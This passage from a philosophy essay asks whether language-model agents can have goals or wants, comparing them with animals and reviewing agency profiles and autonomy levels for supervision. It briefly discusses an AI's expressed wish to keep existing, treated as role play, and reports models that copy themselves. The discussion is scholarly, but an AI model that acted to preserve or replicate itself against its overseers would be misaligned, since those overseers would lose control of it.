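Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar verdict by a more careful route. They apply three conditions for autonomous agency:

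- **Individuality.** The system produces or sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Its own activity sets the standards by which things go well or badly for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. A patient whose nurse looks after him may get exactly what he needs, but the nurse is the one acting.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets three conditions for agency: it maintains itself, its standards are its own, and it is a source of its own activity. "Transforming Agency" argues that ChatGPT fails the first because people build and maintain it, and the second because its standards come from an external error measure. ChatGPT fails the third only partly, because although a prompt sets it going, each word it writes changes what comes next, and tools and memory make it more of a source of what happens.

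Barandiaran and Almendros support the second verdict by saying that a language model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This is no longer accurate, and may never have been, since Gemini 1.5 Pro noted unprompted that its block measurements were doubtful. But it then ignored the note, which tends to support their further claim that such a model has no concern for whether it succeeds.

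Barandiaran and Almendros, unlike Jaeger, don't require life. They think a set of habits can also sustain itself, since acting on a habit strengthens it, and that a person's goals depend partly on an identity built this way. This helps explain wants unrelated to survival, such as wanting a friend's book to sell. It could also apply to machines. Suppose an agent's saved notes shape how it works, and its work shapes the notes it saves. After a year it might have ways of doing things that nobody chose and that its own activity kept going. These might count as habits in their sense.

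### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject this view, give a clear example of it. A man reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one. A language model can draw the same inference. It can't see the rain, but neither could the man when he read the forecast, and it can tell someone else to pick up an umbrella even though it can't do so itself.

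Functionalists usually add that whether a system wants something depends on its present organization, regardless of how that organization came about. On this view, an exact copy of a trained rat wants food as much as the original does, and a goal that came from a developer can be as genuine as one that came from evolution. This is a good answer to the complaint that an algorithm's goals come from outside, but it doesn't rebut the rest of Jaeger's argument, because whether a system is maintaining itself is also a fact about its present organization. The two sides disagree about which kind of organization wanting requires.

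To test this, suppose a machine took over everything that keeps Janet alive. It feeds her, repairs her cells and keeps her warm, and nothing she does can help or harm her body. She would presumably still want a mango. If so, a being can want things even if its own actions don't keep it alive. A defender of Jaeger could reply that Janet's cells are still alive and that her taste for mangoes grew out of a life in which food mattered. But the reply about her past again depends on how the want arose, and the defender would still have to explain what her cells contribute to this particular want.

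The thought experiment removes one reason for saying that a language model couldn't want anything, but it doesn't show that one does. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) argues that when an agent sends a real email on a user's behalf, there is little difference between playing an assistant with a goal and having the goal. But he denies that such an agent has needs or desires of its own. He treats any wish it expresses to go on existing as role play, because it has no body, personal history or memory of its past that would amount to a self worth preserving. He thinks a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between role-playing that wish and having it.

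Reproduction alone wouldn't close the gap between animals and trained systems. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can copy itself with heritable variation and so evolve in Darwin's sense. The tests used small models, and the only real large language model among them, one of the smallest available, couldn't pass on its full competence within the computing budget. These replicators can also set their mutation rate to zero, after which they copy themselves perfectly and stop evolving. Even a successful replicator might have nothing like hunger, since a file that copies itself doesn't have to work to keep existing between copies.

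### Profiles and permissions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes systems along five dimensions instead of a single ladder: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how far it can affect the world directly, how well it can plan for the long term, and whether it can act for reasons. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, so Dung's approach also works for systems that lack the abilities on a ladder's lower rungs.

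A chat model that can only produce text might plan a train journey but not book it. If a developer connects it to a booking site, it ranks higher on the ability to act, though its weights haven't changed. A scrub-jay acts on the world directly, but the evidence that it plans is disputed. We could rank one system above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Neither the chat model nor the jay would then rank above the other, which seems right.

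Profiles have problems too. Someone has to choose the dimensions, and they may overlap, since a system can hardly plan without pursuing something. Jaeger would say that the list omits the dimension that matters, which is whether anything is good or bad for the system itself. Adding it as a sixth dimension would at least make the disagreement visible. As with the cluster view of wanting, we would still have to decide which features count most.

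Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel drew up similar profiles for governance in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), using an agent's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues returned to a single scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) but defined its levels by the user's role, so an agent that arranges travel could work at any of them.

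| Level | The user's role | How the travel agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It looks up trains when the user asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | It and the user draft the itinerary together |
| 3 | Consultant | It plans the trip and asks what the user prefers |
| 4 | Approver | It books what it can and asks before spending a large sum |
| 5 | Observer | It books everything while the user watches and can stop it |

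Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A developer could move an agent from level 5 to level 4 by requiring it to ask before paying, and it would still pursue the same trip in the same way and correct the same mistakes. Similarly, a prisoner may do very little without permission, but he doesn't want things any less than his guards do. Conversely, a thermostat works with almost no supervision, because nobody approves each switch of the heater.

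Autonomy levels depend on ability as well as permission, since an agent that can't recover from a canceled train will need help whatever its settings allow. But even a reliable level 5 agent may rank low on every other measure of purposiveness. The levels are useful for deciding how closely to supervise an agent, and a simple program with access to a bank account may deserve closer supervision than a sophisticated planner without it.

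### Comparisons that still work

Comparing a whole animal with a whole model ("about as smart as a mouse") is not very informative, because it encourages inferences about abilities that nobody has tested. Comparing what the two say or signal about their needs is hardly better. A toddler's statement that she is hungry is good evidence because she felt hunger long before she learned the word, whereas a model learned to produce the sentence without ever being hungry.

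The comparisons between animals and trained systems that remain informative apply the same intervention to both. Researchers can devalue a reward, or deliver it just as often without the act that used to earn it. These tests examine what controls an act now, so they work the same way whether evolution, a lifetime of learning or a training run produced the behavior, provided researchers rule out imitation when they test a language model.

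Studying trained systems can also correct ideas about animals. The Sokoban network developed something like planning from reward alone, with no built-in model of the rules. This weakens the argument that animals need a separate mechanism to plan, though it doesn't show that any animal acquired planning that way.

Researchers can also add or remove a single capacity in a trained system, which is rarely possible with animals. They could give two copies of an agent the same tasks but make one copy's computing time depend on its success, so that it would run slower after failing and stop if its time ran out. If that copy became quicker to abandon worthless outcomes, it would be evidence that having something to lose changes how a system pursues its goals. Jaeger would object that the experimenters invented the need, and the result wouldn't show that the agent minded stopping. It would still help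 show whether needs make behavior more sensitive to value, a narrower question that animal studies can't easily isolate.
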